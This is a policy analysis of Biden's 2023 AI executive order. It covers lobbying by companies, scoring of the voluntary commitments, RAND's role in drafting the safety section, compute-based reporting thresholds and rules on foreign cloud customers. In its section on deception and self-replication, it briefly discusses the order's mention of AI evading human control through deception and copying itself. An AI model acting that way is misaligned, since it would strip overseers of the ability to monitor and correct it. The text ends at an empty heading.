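On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of models "above a threshold of capabilities". Some experts applauded and others were scornful, according to AIwire (2023). Nine days later, Microsoft proposed a new agency to license highly capable models. It also wanted licenses for the data centers that train and run them, Fortune (2023) reported.

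Microsoft's paper had five main proposals, and the order partly reflects several of them. The company wanted cloud providers and developers to verify who their customers were, and Biden ordered a rule of that kind for foreign customers. It also wanted "safety brakes" on AI that controls power grids and similar systems. Section 4.3 directed agencies to assess AI's risks to critical infrastructure, add NIST's risk framework to their guidance for operators and begin work on making parts of that guidance mandatory. The paper also urged the government to build on the NIST framework, which the order does repeatedly. But a 2020 law had already directed NIST, a federal agency, to write the framework, so the administration had little need for Microsoft's recommendation.

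In September, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) endorsed a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for an independent body to license AI models and uses. The senators also wanted to make AI companies legally accountable for harm. None of Microsoft's five headings in May had mentioned liability.

Biden's order did not require a license or approval before release, and it did not impose liability. A company could have reported alarming test results and released the model the next day. These omissions probably reflected the limits of presidential authority rather than a defeat for the companies or a favor to them. A general licensing system would almost certainly have needed a statute, and Zients said in July that the administration needed legislation for "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable", according to Axios' *Zients says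 Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023). Liability rules also come from legislatures and courts. Altman and Microsoft had addressed their main request to Congress, which did not act on it.

### NIST's guidance and the labeling work

NIST did most of what section 4.1 called for, and AI companies took part in the work. In early 2024 the Commerce Department set up a consortium to advise on matters including red-teaming, capability evaluations and watermarking. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI joined, along with universities, advocacy groups and government contractors, according to GZERO Media's *Biden preaches AI safety*.

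On 26 July 2024, the day of its deadline, NIST published a generative AI companion to its risk framework. The companion describes twelve risks, from help with weapons to confidently stated false information, and suggests more than 200 actions for managing them. On the same day, NIST released a guide to secure software development for AI models and draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. It published a second draft of the misuse guidelines in January 2025 but had not finished them when Trump took office.

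NIST published the final version of its report on AI-generated content in November 2024. The report reviewed watermarks, records of a file's origin and software that tries to detect AI output, and found that each has weaknesses and none is enough alone. OMB's guidance on the government's own content, a later step in section 4.5, was not due until June 2025 and was left unfinished.

NIST's finished documents survived the revocation, but they could still be revised. The 2025 Action Plan recommends removing misinformation and diversity from the risk framework, which would affect subjects that the framework's generative AI companion covers at length under the headings of information integrity and harmful bias.

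California later enacted a stronger version of the companies' labeling pledge. Its AI Transparency Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. Legislators later postponed its start to August 2026. The law closely resembles the pledge, but European lawmakers were working on similar rules, so California may not have taken the idea from Washington.

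### Whether the companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check on the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They scored 16 companies: the 15 signatories of 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for each indicator that documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed it had met.

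Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the researchers counted a company as "empowering" its trust and safety team if it had a named team with adequate resources or real authority over risks, and only Google and Inflection met that standard.

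The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. Averages also differed greatly between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
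| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The highest figure is misleading because companies that made no audio or images automatically got full marks. The eight that did averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result. There are two figures for model weights because the paper gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Weight protection is the lowest-scoring commitment either way. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks on the White House's list.

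A low score is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it looks, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points. The order's approach was better suited to security because a company can tell the government things that it would be unwise to publish.

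The scores may also be too generous in places. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected. Without a comparison to what companies were doing before July 2023, the scores can't show whether the pledges changed their behavior. Melissa Heikkilä did an earlier check for MIT Technology Review in 2024, relying on the companies' own answers. She found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information, and Wang and colleagues say her findings largely agree with theirs.

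The commitments had never depended on the order, so Trump's revocation did not cancel them. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. No federal regulation fits that description. A company could argue that the European Union's AI Act does, because its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and the commitments don't specify whose regulations count.

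The Trump administration has since returned to voluntary arrangements but has disclosed less about them. The 2023 pledges were public, so outsiders could score companies against them. In August 2026 the administration completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies will know the details.

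### Whether the order favored the largest companies

Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, objected to the July commitments on the day the companies made them. He told NPR that established firms like such arrangements because they can shape them to their own benefit while newcomers have no say. Andreessen made much the same charge against the order.

The order's reporting duties did little to keep out new competitors, since they bound only the largest developers, for whom a report was a trivial expense. A licensing requirement would have been a greater barrier, because large companies have the lawyers and safety staff to get a license quickly. Microsoft, which wanted licensed data centers, also owns one of the world's largest cloud businesses. The strongest evidence of corporate self-interest therefore concerns licensing, which Biden did not adopt. The motive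 is still uncertain, since Altman asked for a threshold that would have exempted less capable models.

A weaker version of the charge is better supported. The order required companies to report on subjects they had already accepted, and it contained none of the measures likely to cost them most, such as mandatory outside audits or a security standard for weights. The scores are also consistent with the first signatories having agreed to what suited them. The seven companies of July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better, but larger safety teams could explain the difference equally well.

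But newcomers also escaped the costly measures, so leniency gave the large companies little advantage over them. People who wanted stricter rules for everyone had more reason to complain. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR in July 2023 that companies should be part of the conversation but "should not be leading" it. By then the White House had held listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, but it negotiated the commitments with the companies. The order's first list of required test results also left out discrimination.

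## Extinction-risk groups, RAND and the drafting of the safety section

The definitions in Biden's order mention AI that deceives people to escape their control, and section 4, on safety and security, mentions AI that copies itself. Existential-risk organizations had warned about such systems for much of 2023, mostly in open letters, and had asked for far stronger measures than Biden chose. RAND was more directly involved, since its staff advised the White House during the drafting. The research organization runs three federally funded research centers for the Defense Department and one for the Department of Homeland Security.

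### The open letters

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audits. Nearly 32,000 people have signed the letter.

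The letter also recommended government policies, which are easier to compare with the order than the pause is. The signatories wanted a regulator for AI, liability for harm that AI causes, and an auditing and certification system. They also wanted governments to track highly capable systems and "large pools of computational capability", support watermarking, fund technical safety research, and prepare institutions for economic and political disruption.

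Biden's order required reports on large models and computing clusters, started work on watermarks, and directed NIST to begin creating guidance for evaluating and auditing dangerous capabilities. Section 4 created no new regulator, certification or liability.

The overlap on tracking computing power is weaker evidence of the Future of Life Institute letter's influence than it looks, because RAND's president, Jason Matheny, a well-connected former White House official, had made a similar suggestion to senators two weeks earlier. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) advised them on 8 March to treat AI hardware as critical infrastructure and to consider tracking where it goes and what people do with it. He also suggested that they consider a regulatory framework for AI.

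On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for computer science, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The statement contained no policy proposals, so it can't be the source of any particular provision. According to its preamble, people find it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and the statement was meant to "open up discussion" (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). It may have made officials more comfortable with the subject, but the White House was already asking companies for safety commitments by then.

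Bruce Reed led the government-wide policy effort on AI, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. When he explained to reporters why Biden worried about a rogue system, he mentioned a film but neither of the letters.

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 25 October 2023, this time with Encode Justice, a youth organization. They called for three US policies in a joint letter whose title referred to AI licensing. The letter appeared one day before Biden's final review of the order, too late to have changed much.

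Biden's order did not pause AI development or require a license for it. *On the Executive Order*, a close reading on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about existential risk, concluded that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government". The institute has since asked for more, calling in September 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed that statement.

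### Deception and self-replication in the text

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model gives the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" as an example of a dangerous ability (section 3(k)(iii)). Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) required developers to report test results on subjects including self-replication.

Both phrases express fears that existential-risk organizations had been trying to spread, and the dates allow for influence. But the wording gives little reason to think the drafters took them from the letters. The question in the pause letter, whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", is much more general, and the extinction statement names no mechanism. The July commitments are a closer source for self-replication, which they list among the subjects for testing.

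The phrases also had little legal effect. The dangers in the definition are examples, so a model could meet the definition without being able to deceive anyone. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty to report depended on computing power, regardless of whether a model showed signs of deception. The item on self-replication was temporary and did not require any test.

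The tasks that section 4 gave to agencies are a better guide to Biden's priorities, and most of them concern weapons, cyberattacks and infrastructure. The order required the Energy Department to build tools to test whether AI could produce nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. This list was a minimum, so the department could have added loss of control, but Biden did not require it. The Department of Homeland Security had to study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and the Defense Department had to commission a study of biological risks from the National Academies. Section 4 gave no agency a comparable assignment to study systems that resist human control. Security officials could have asked for nearly all of this work without any influence from either open letter.

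### Alstott's six recommendations

On 19 September 2023, 41 days before President Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. He had worked on technology and national security at the White House, in the Office of Science and Technology Policy and on the National Security Council. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) warned that capable AI could speed the spread of biological, cyber and nuclear weapons and of "progressively more general intelligence". Lists of weapons do not ordinarily include general intelligence, and its inclusion illustrates how close the concerns of security specialists and existential-risk organizations had become at RAND.

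Alstott recommended six actions. The table compares them with section 4.

| Alstott's recommendation | Nearest provision in section 4 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and verify customers who run very large computations | Owners report each cluster's existence, location and computing power; Commerce proposes rules on foreign cloud customers | A security standard; checks on American customers |
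| Developers of the largest models follow security procedures to prevent theft and leaks | Developers report what protections they use | Any required level of security |
| Independent assessors review the same models before and during training and before release; unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests | Independent assessment; power to delay a release |
| A safe harbor in which companies and government share safety problems | None | Everything |
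| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, verify their customers | A framework that includes customer screening; agencies make its use a condition of research funding | A duty on sellers whose customers have no federal funding |
| Sellers screen genetic material above a set length for danger | The same framework and funding condition, applied to DNA sequences | The same general duty; a set length |

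On 13 September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six" of these recommendations. The letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites the two documents but does not compare them item by item. Comparing them supports a weaker claim, that Section 4 covers the subjects of five recommendations but carries out none of them in full.

Biden's order differed most from Alstott's proposals where they would have burdened companies most. Alstott compared the independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which a company cannot launch until officials agree. Asked about it at the hearing, he said officials could check certain models and "give a green light or a red light", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). That amounts to a license for each release,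 although Alstott did not use the word. The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

Biden left the question of stronger rules open in one place. In Section 4.4, he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The recommendations could include required safety evaluations. Biden therefore asked for advice on something like Alstott's third proposal, but only for these weapons, and did not adopt it.

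The safe harbor is the only recommendation with no counterpart in section 4. A safe harbor protects companies that reveal a flaw from customer lawsuits and regulatory penalties, which may otherwise make them hesitate to come forward. Biden could have told agencies to treat such reports leniently, but a president cannot cancel other people's right to sue, so a full safe harbor would have needed an act of Congress.

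For the same reason, a gap in the table may not be a rejection. Alstott was speaking to senators, who could write new law, so he could reasonably ask for more than a president could order. The public record doesn't show whether RAND suggested milder versions to the White House or suggested the full versions and was turned down.

Both documents use a threshold of 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Alstott suggested that the security requirement and the assessments apply to models trained with more operations than that, and Biden used the same number as the temporary threshold for developers' reports. This match is better evidence of a connection than anything else in the table, but Cruz did not cite it to support his claim.

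However, an official who wanted a round number that would exempt existing models could have arrived at 10^26 independently, since Alstott described it as several times larger than any system yet built. The White House had also been preparing the order publicly since July, and if RAND was already helping with it by September, Alstott may have been repeating a number from the drafts. In the spoken testimony, Alstott left the figure out and mentioned only models "several times larger than any AI system made today".

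The order's other numbers differ from those in the testimony. It has a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which the testimony does not include. Alstott wanted the government to know about clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, but the order set the threshold at a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, has a top rated speed of about 4 × 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 of them would reach only about 40 percent of that threshold. Many of the clusters Alstott had in mind would not have had to be reported.

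### RAND's work for the White House

The testimony is only indirect evidence, but RAND has acknowledged a part in the drafting. Politico reported in December 2023 that a senior information scientist at RAND (Alstott's title) and others there had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. Cruz's letter repeats that report and adds that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order.

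RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes him as saying that RAND researches important topics and then shares the research.

These accounts are closer than they sound, since an initial recommendation can take the form of draft text. They differ on how much RAND wrote and how much of it survived. RAND was replying to criticism and had a reason to play down its role, so it probably did at least as much as it described. Politico's account could be nearer the truth, but "substantial" could describe the length of the drafts or their effect on the order. Without the drafts, nobody can tell whether the White House kept RAND's wording or only the topics it covered.

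Cruz's letter is less reliable on what the order did. Cruz, then the Commerce Committee's senior Republican, wrote that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model", but the reporting duty covered only the largest. He also called Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. It is a separate foundation, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Cruz spent much of the letter accusing RAND of helping the administration censor social media, which has little bearing on who wrote section 4.

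Cruz asked some good questions. He wanted RAND to explain in detail its role in the order and to name everyone there who had advised the government on it before publication. He also asked who at RAND had been paid by another organization since Biden took office.

### Grants, fellowships and borrowed staff

The question about outside pay arose because Open Philanthropy was a major donor to both RAND and many of the groups campaigning on existential risk. Cruz said it gave RAND $16 million in 2023. *RAND Corporation* (2023), a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists $10.5 million of that, awarded in October, the month Biden signed the order. The rest appears to be a gift from April.

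Matheny could spend the October money as he chose, and he divided it among a training program in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a center for research on China, and a fund for research that policymakers could use. Open Philanthropy later gave another $2.5 million on similar terms, and said it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work in intelligence research, at Georgetown University and in the White House. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* gives a total of $25 million, more than the sum of these gifts.

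The listed purposes do not include work on the order. The research fund comes closest, but that gift was awarded in October, too late to have paid for testimony in September or for drafts that the White House had already received. The April gift came early enough to have paid for that work, but Matheny had recommended hardware tracking and a regulatory framework in March, before either gift.

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside government. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized a Politico investigation that had found more than a dozen Open Philanthropy AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a fellow and were helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose plan with Josh Hawley included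 licenses for AI models, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

Some of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, an Open Philanthropy-funded group that places AI specialists in agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Matheny sits on Horizon's board, according to Cruz's letter.

Critics told Politico that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. They feared that the fellows would draw Congress toward distant risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. That is a reasonable worry about legislation, but it is weak evidence of the fellows' influence on the order. Lazzaro's summary mentions fellows at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security but none at the White House, where officials wrote the text. Fellows at the departments could have commented on drafts, but no public account reports that they did.

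Other organizations in the same field arrived too late to have much influence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose parent organization had received Open Philanthropy money for AI governance work, had been publishing for only about a month when the order came out, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

Donors concerned about extinction were also not the first to support White House technology staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organization of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office and had a similar arrangement for others there. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies.

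In April 2026, documents on Ben Buchanan's hiring linked him, one of the order's main authors, to this pattern. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which usually keep paying them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny used the law to bring Buchanan into the White House while working there himself between March 2021 and June 2022.

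Buchanan came from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021, so he could have benefited from a policy that helped the company. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

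The documents are less damaging than the headline. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. The documents also concern an appointment made at least a year before work on the order began. The Examiner connects Buchanan most closely to the restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which was not part of the order.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts. He did not address the broader complaint that a single donor had paid for much of the field from which the White House chose its experts.

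### Did money, expertise or existing views shape section 4?

The harshest explanation is that donors bought the policy. Cruz went further, arguing that large AI companies were using borrowed staff to promote an "anti-competitive agenda". RAND did have personal ties to AI companies. Matheny was one of the five trustees who oversee Anthropic, and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

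But if the donors or their grantees were trying to buy a policy, they got little of what they had asked for. Section 4 did not impose a pause, require licenses or independent audits, or let the government stop a release. Its main duties were light and fell on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy's grantees did not all give the same advice either. Dewey Murdick, who ran the Georgetown center by 2023, testified beside Alstott and disagreed with him about one of RAND's main concerns. Alstott said AI could already help terrorists with biological attacks. Murdick replied that information about dangerous pathogens was already very easy to get and that other measures, such as DNA screening, probably deserved higher priority. He also said nobody yet knew how to build superintelligent systems, though he wanted the government to watch for signs of them. Open Philanthropy had supported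 both organizations heavily, so this disagreement is some evidence that it was not trying to buy a single message.

RAND says it supplied expertise that officials requested. The hearing shows why they might have needed it. Senator Mitt Romney, who said he was more frightened than hopeful about AI, told the witnesses that he understood "about half" of their recommendations and doubted that Congress could turn them into a bill. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, who had recently left the Defense Department, described a "dramatic shortage" of AI talent in government. Given that shortage, a White House office with a deadline would have had good reason to ask former colleagues for draft language, and Alstott had worked in two of the offices concerned.

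Advice isn't neutral just because the White House asked for it. Someone who drafts a provision chooses which dangers to name and where to set a threshold, and busy officials may keep those choices. If RAND did propose the threshold of 10^26 operations, it decided which companies would be the first to report.

There is also good evidence that security officials held many of these views before RAND's staff wrote anything for Biden. The rules on foreign cloud customers extend Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021. Matheny had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research office and worked in Biden's White House. Before Alstott spoke at the hearing, Romney listed expert testing before release and control over powerful chips among the ideas senators had already heard.

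This explanation fits most of section 4 better than the other explanations do, because it accounts for the emphasis on weapons, hackers and foreign customers. It is less able to explain why the order mentions self-replication and why its definitions include the phrase about deception, because neither subject had as long a history in security policy.

Donors' influence is hard to separate from the views security officials already held, though. Matheny and Buchanan had both worked at a center funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy, and one brought the other into the White House. The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, and Matheny had a career in intelligence research before Open Philanthropy funded his work. The money probably changed few minds, but it allowed people with these concerns to build research careers in Washington and be available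 when the White House wanted advice. That influence began years before the order and is much harder to document than a grant dated October 2023.

There is therefore stronger evidence that RAND influenced section 4 than that the organizations behind the open letters did. RAND admits to giving recommendations, its staff knew the officials involved, and one of its researchers had published the order's main threshold six weeks before the order. The White House mostly accepted a way for the government to learn about the largest models and left out the controls that Alstott had wanted to build on that information.

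## Reports on the largest training runs and on foreign cloud customers

Biden made his most direct demands on private companies in section 4.2 of the order. He required developers of the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department, and he told Commerce to propose rules on foreigners who rent American computing power. Commerce had not finished either set of rules when Trump revoked the order. But California and New York wrote the order's main threshold into state law. In November 2026, the Trump administration also restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips far more tightly than Biden had proposed.

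### Who had to report, and what

The order's text in the Federal Register required companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models to report on their model weights and red-team tests. They also had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. Because intent alone triggered these duties, officials would have learned of a large model before its training began.

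The duty to report computing clusters applied to more people but required less information. Any company, individual or organization that acquired, built or held a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. An owner who rented out the whole cluster and never trained a model still had to report it, but did not have to name the customers.

Biden told Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it did, these thresholds applied:

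| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| General AI model | More than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) in training |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with machines linked at over 100 gigabits per second |

The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because these models are much smaller than chatbots but could still help someone design a pathogen. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the order, which defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose one, so a model trained only on genetic sequences may not qualify. Commerce later planned a separate survey for biological models.

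### How much computing the thresholds represent

A cluster exactly at the threshold has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, it would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. No cluster runs at its maximum for that long, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of the maximum, a realistic figure for a large training run, the same job takes about 29 days.

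The number of chips in such a cluster depends on which speed rating one uses, and the order did not specify one. Nvidia gives its H100 chip different ratings for numbers of different lengths, because the chip processes shorter numbers faster. It also gives a doubled rating for "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, but developers rarely use sparsity in training. The table compares the resulting chip counts with Alstott's proposed threshold of 10,000 chips.

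| Rating used for the H100 | Operations per second | Chips needed to reach 10^20 | Share of the threshold reached by 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, with sparsity | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 | 40% |
| 8-bit numbers, without sparsity | 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 | 20% |
| 16-bit numbers, without sparsity | 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 | 10% |

The model threshold partly closed the gap between Biden's cluster threshold and Alstott's. Running at 40 percent of their 16-bit rating, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. Their owner would not have had to report the cluster, but a company that trained a model on it for that long would have had to report the model.

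Far more organizations could reach the biological threshold. A hundred H100s, again at the 16-bit rating and 40 percent use, would pass 10^23 operations in about 29 days, and a well-funded university laboratory could afford that.

When Commerce later asked for public comments, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objected to thresholds of this kind in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024). Computing power is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the number of dangerous models below a fixed threshold grows every year, while a model above it may be harmless. Its advantage is that a developer knows roughly how much computing a model will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. That makes the measure more suitable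 for a duty to report plans than for a license, because reporting a harmless model takes only some paperwork, whereas a license could delay its release.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reports

Commerce answered the Republican critics by relying on the Defense Production Act's separate power to gather information. It set out the legal argument in its proposed reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, September 2024).

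The Act lets the president require reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer it. Congress specified that he can require information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, a term that covers homeland security as well as military production.

Commerce then tried to connect each kind of report to defense production. It argued that makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would fall behind foreign competitors without the best models. Officials therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models to decide whether to stimulate development. Test results would show whether a model was reliable enough to put into military equipment, and details of a company's security would show whether an enemy could disable or manipulate the model. Commerce also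 wanted to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

The argument is strongest for the reports on clusters and training plans, which cover ordinary questions about industrial capacity. The critics' claim that AI was not in short supply is a weak objection here, because the government may need a survey to find out whether there is a shortage. The argument is weaker for the results of tests of whether a model can copy itself or help terrorists make a biological weapon. Commerce wrote that these results would show whether the defense industry needed investment, but their more obvious use is to warn officials about a dangerous product. A court could have upheld some of the questions and struck down others.

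The frequency of the reports was another weak point. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge, said the rule would build on a "long history" of defense industry surveys. But a survey normally studies an industry at one time, and Commerce proposed quarterly reports with no end date, which look more like supervision. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The statute's words "in his discretion" would still have helped the government, which probably had the better case for the basic duty to report.

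### From a survey to an unfinished rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (which also runs export controls) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. By September it had answers from major AI developers and computing providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

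Those answers are not public. The Act forbids officials to publish them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. Commerce wrote in September that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the companies had probably reported more about their plans, clusters and security than about finished models.

The proposed rule would have replaced the survey with a permanent system. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it had or planned to have within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fill in anything missing and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop filing.

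The rule would also have let the bureau ask about topics beyond the order's list. The bureau's questions had to cover the subjects in section 4.2 but "may not be limited to" them. But the rule set no security standard and required no particular test.

Commerce proposed several changes to the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which could have excluded some older facilities. It also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center, so owners could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between neighboring buildings with a fast enough connection. Finally, it excluded sparsity from the calculation, which removes the most generous row of the table above and doubles the minimum number of H100s from 25,000 to 50,000.

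The reporting burden was small at first, which supports the administration's claim that the requirement was modest. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15, each would have spent about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Commerce expected the number of companies to grow unless it raised the thresholds.

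The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not finalized. Trump then revoked the order, which halted the reporting requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025).

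The government kept the legal power to ask for this information. Commerce's authority under the Act came from a 2012 Obama order, which was not among those Trump revoked on his first day. As long as the Act remained in force, a president could send a new survey to collect the same information without approval from Congress.

### Foreign cloud customers

Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent similar chips from a cloud provider. In Executive Order 13984, Trump had directed Commerce to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Commerce had not yet proposed a full rule when Biden addressed the subject in section 4.2 of his 2023 order.

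Biden added a requirement that American providers would have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer paid to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and who the customer was. Until Commerce set its own test, a model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A foreign company that passed 10^26 operations by training for ten months on a smaller cluster would therefore not have triggered a report.

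The order also extended the system to foreign resellers, companies abroad that buy American cloud services and sell them on. Otherwise, a customer could have avoided the checks by renting through a reseller. Resellers would have to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses used to reach the account. An American provider would have to stop supplying any reseller that did not report training runs. Commerce could exempt providers from some of the identity checks, for example where a reseller followed good security practices.

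Commerce published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024 that combined the identity checks from Trump's 2021 order with the reports on training from Biden's. It had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. The revocation of Biden's order removed his instruction to Commerce, but Trump's order remained a basis for identity checks.

Commerce revived part of the idea in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. An exporter applying for a license must describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for preventing unauthorized remote use, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The exporter must also list intended cloud users in China and several other countries. These requirements apply only to companies seeking these licenses, whereas the 2024 proposal covered American cloud providers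 in general.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

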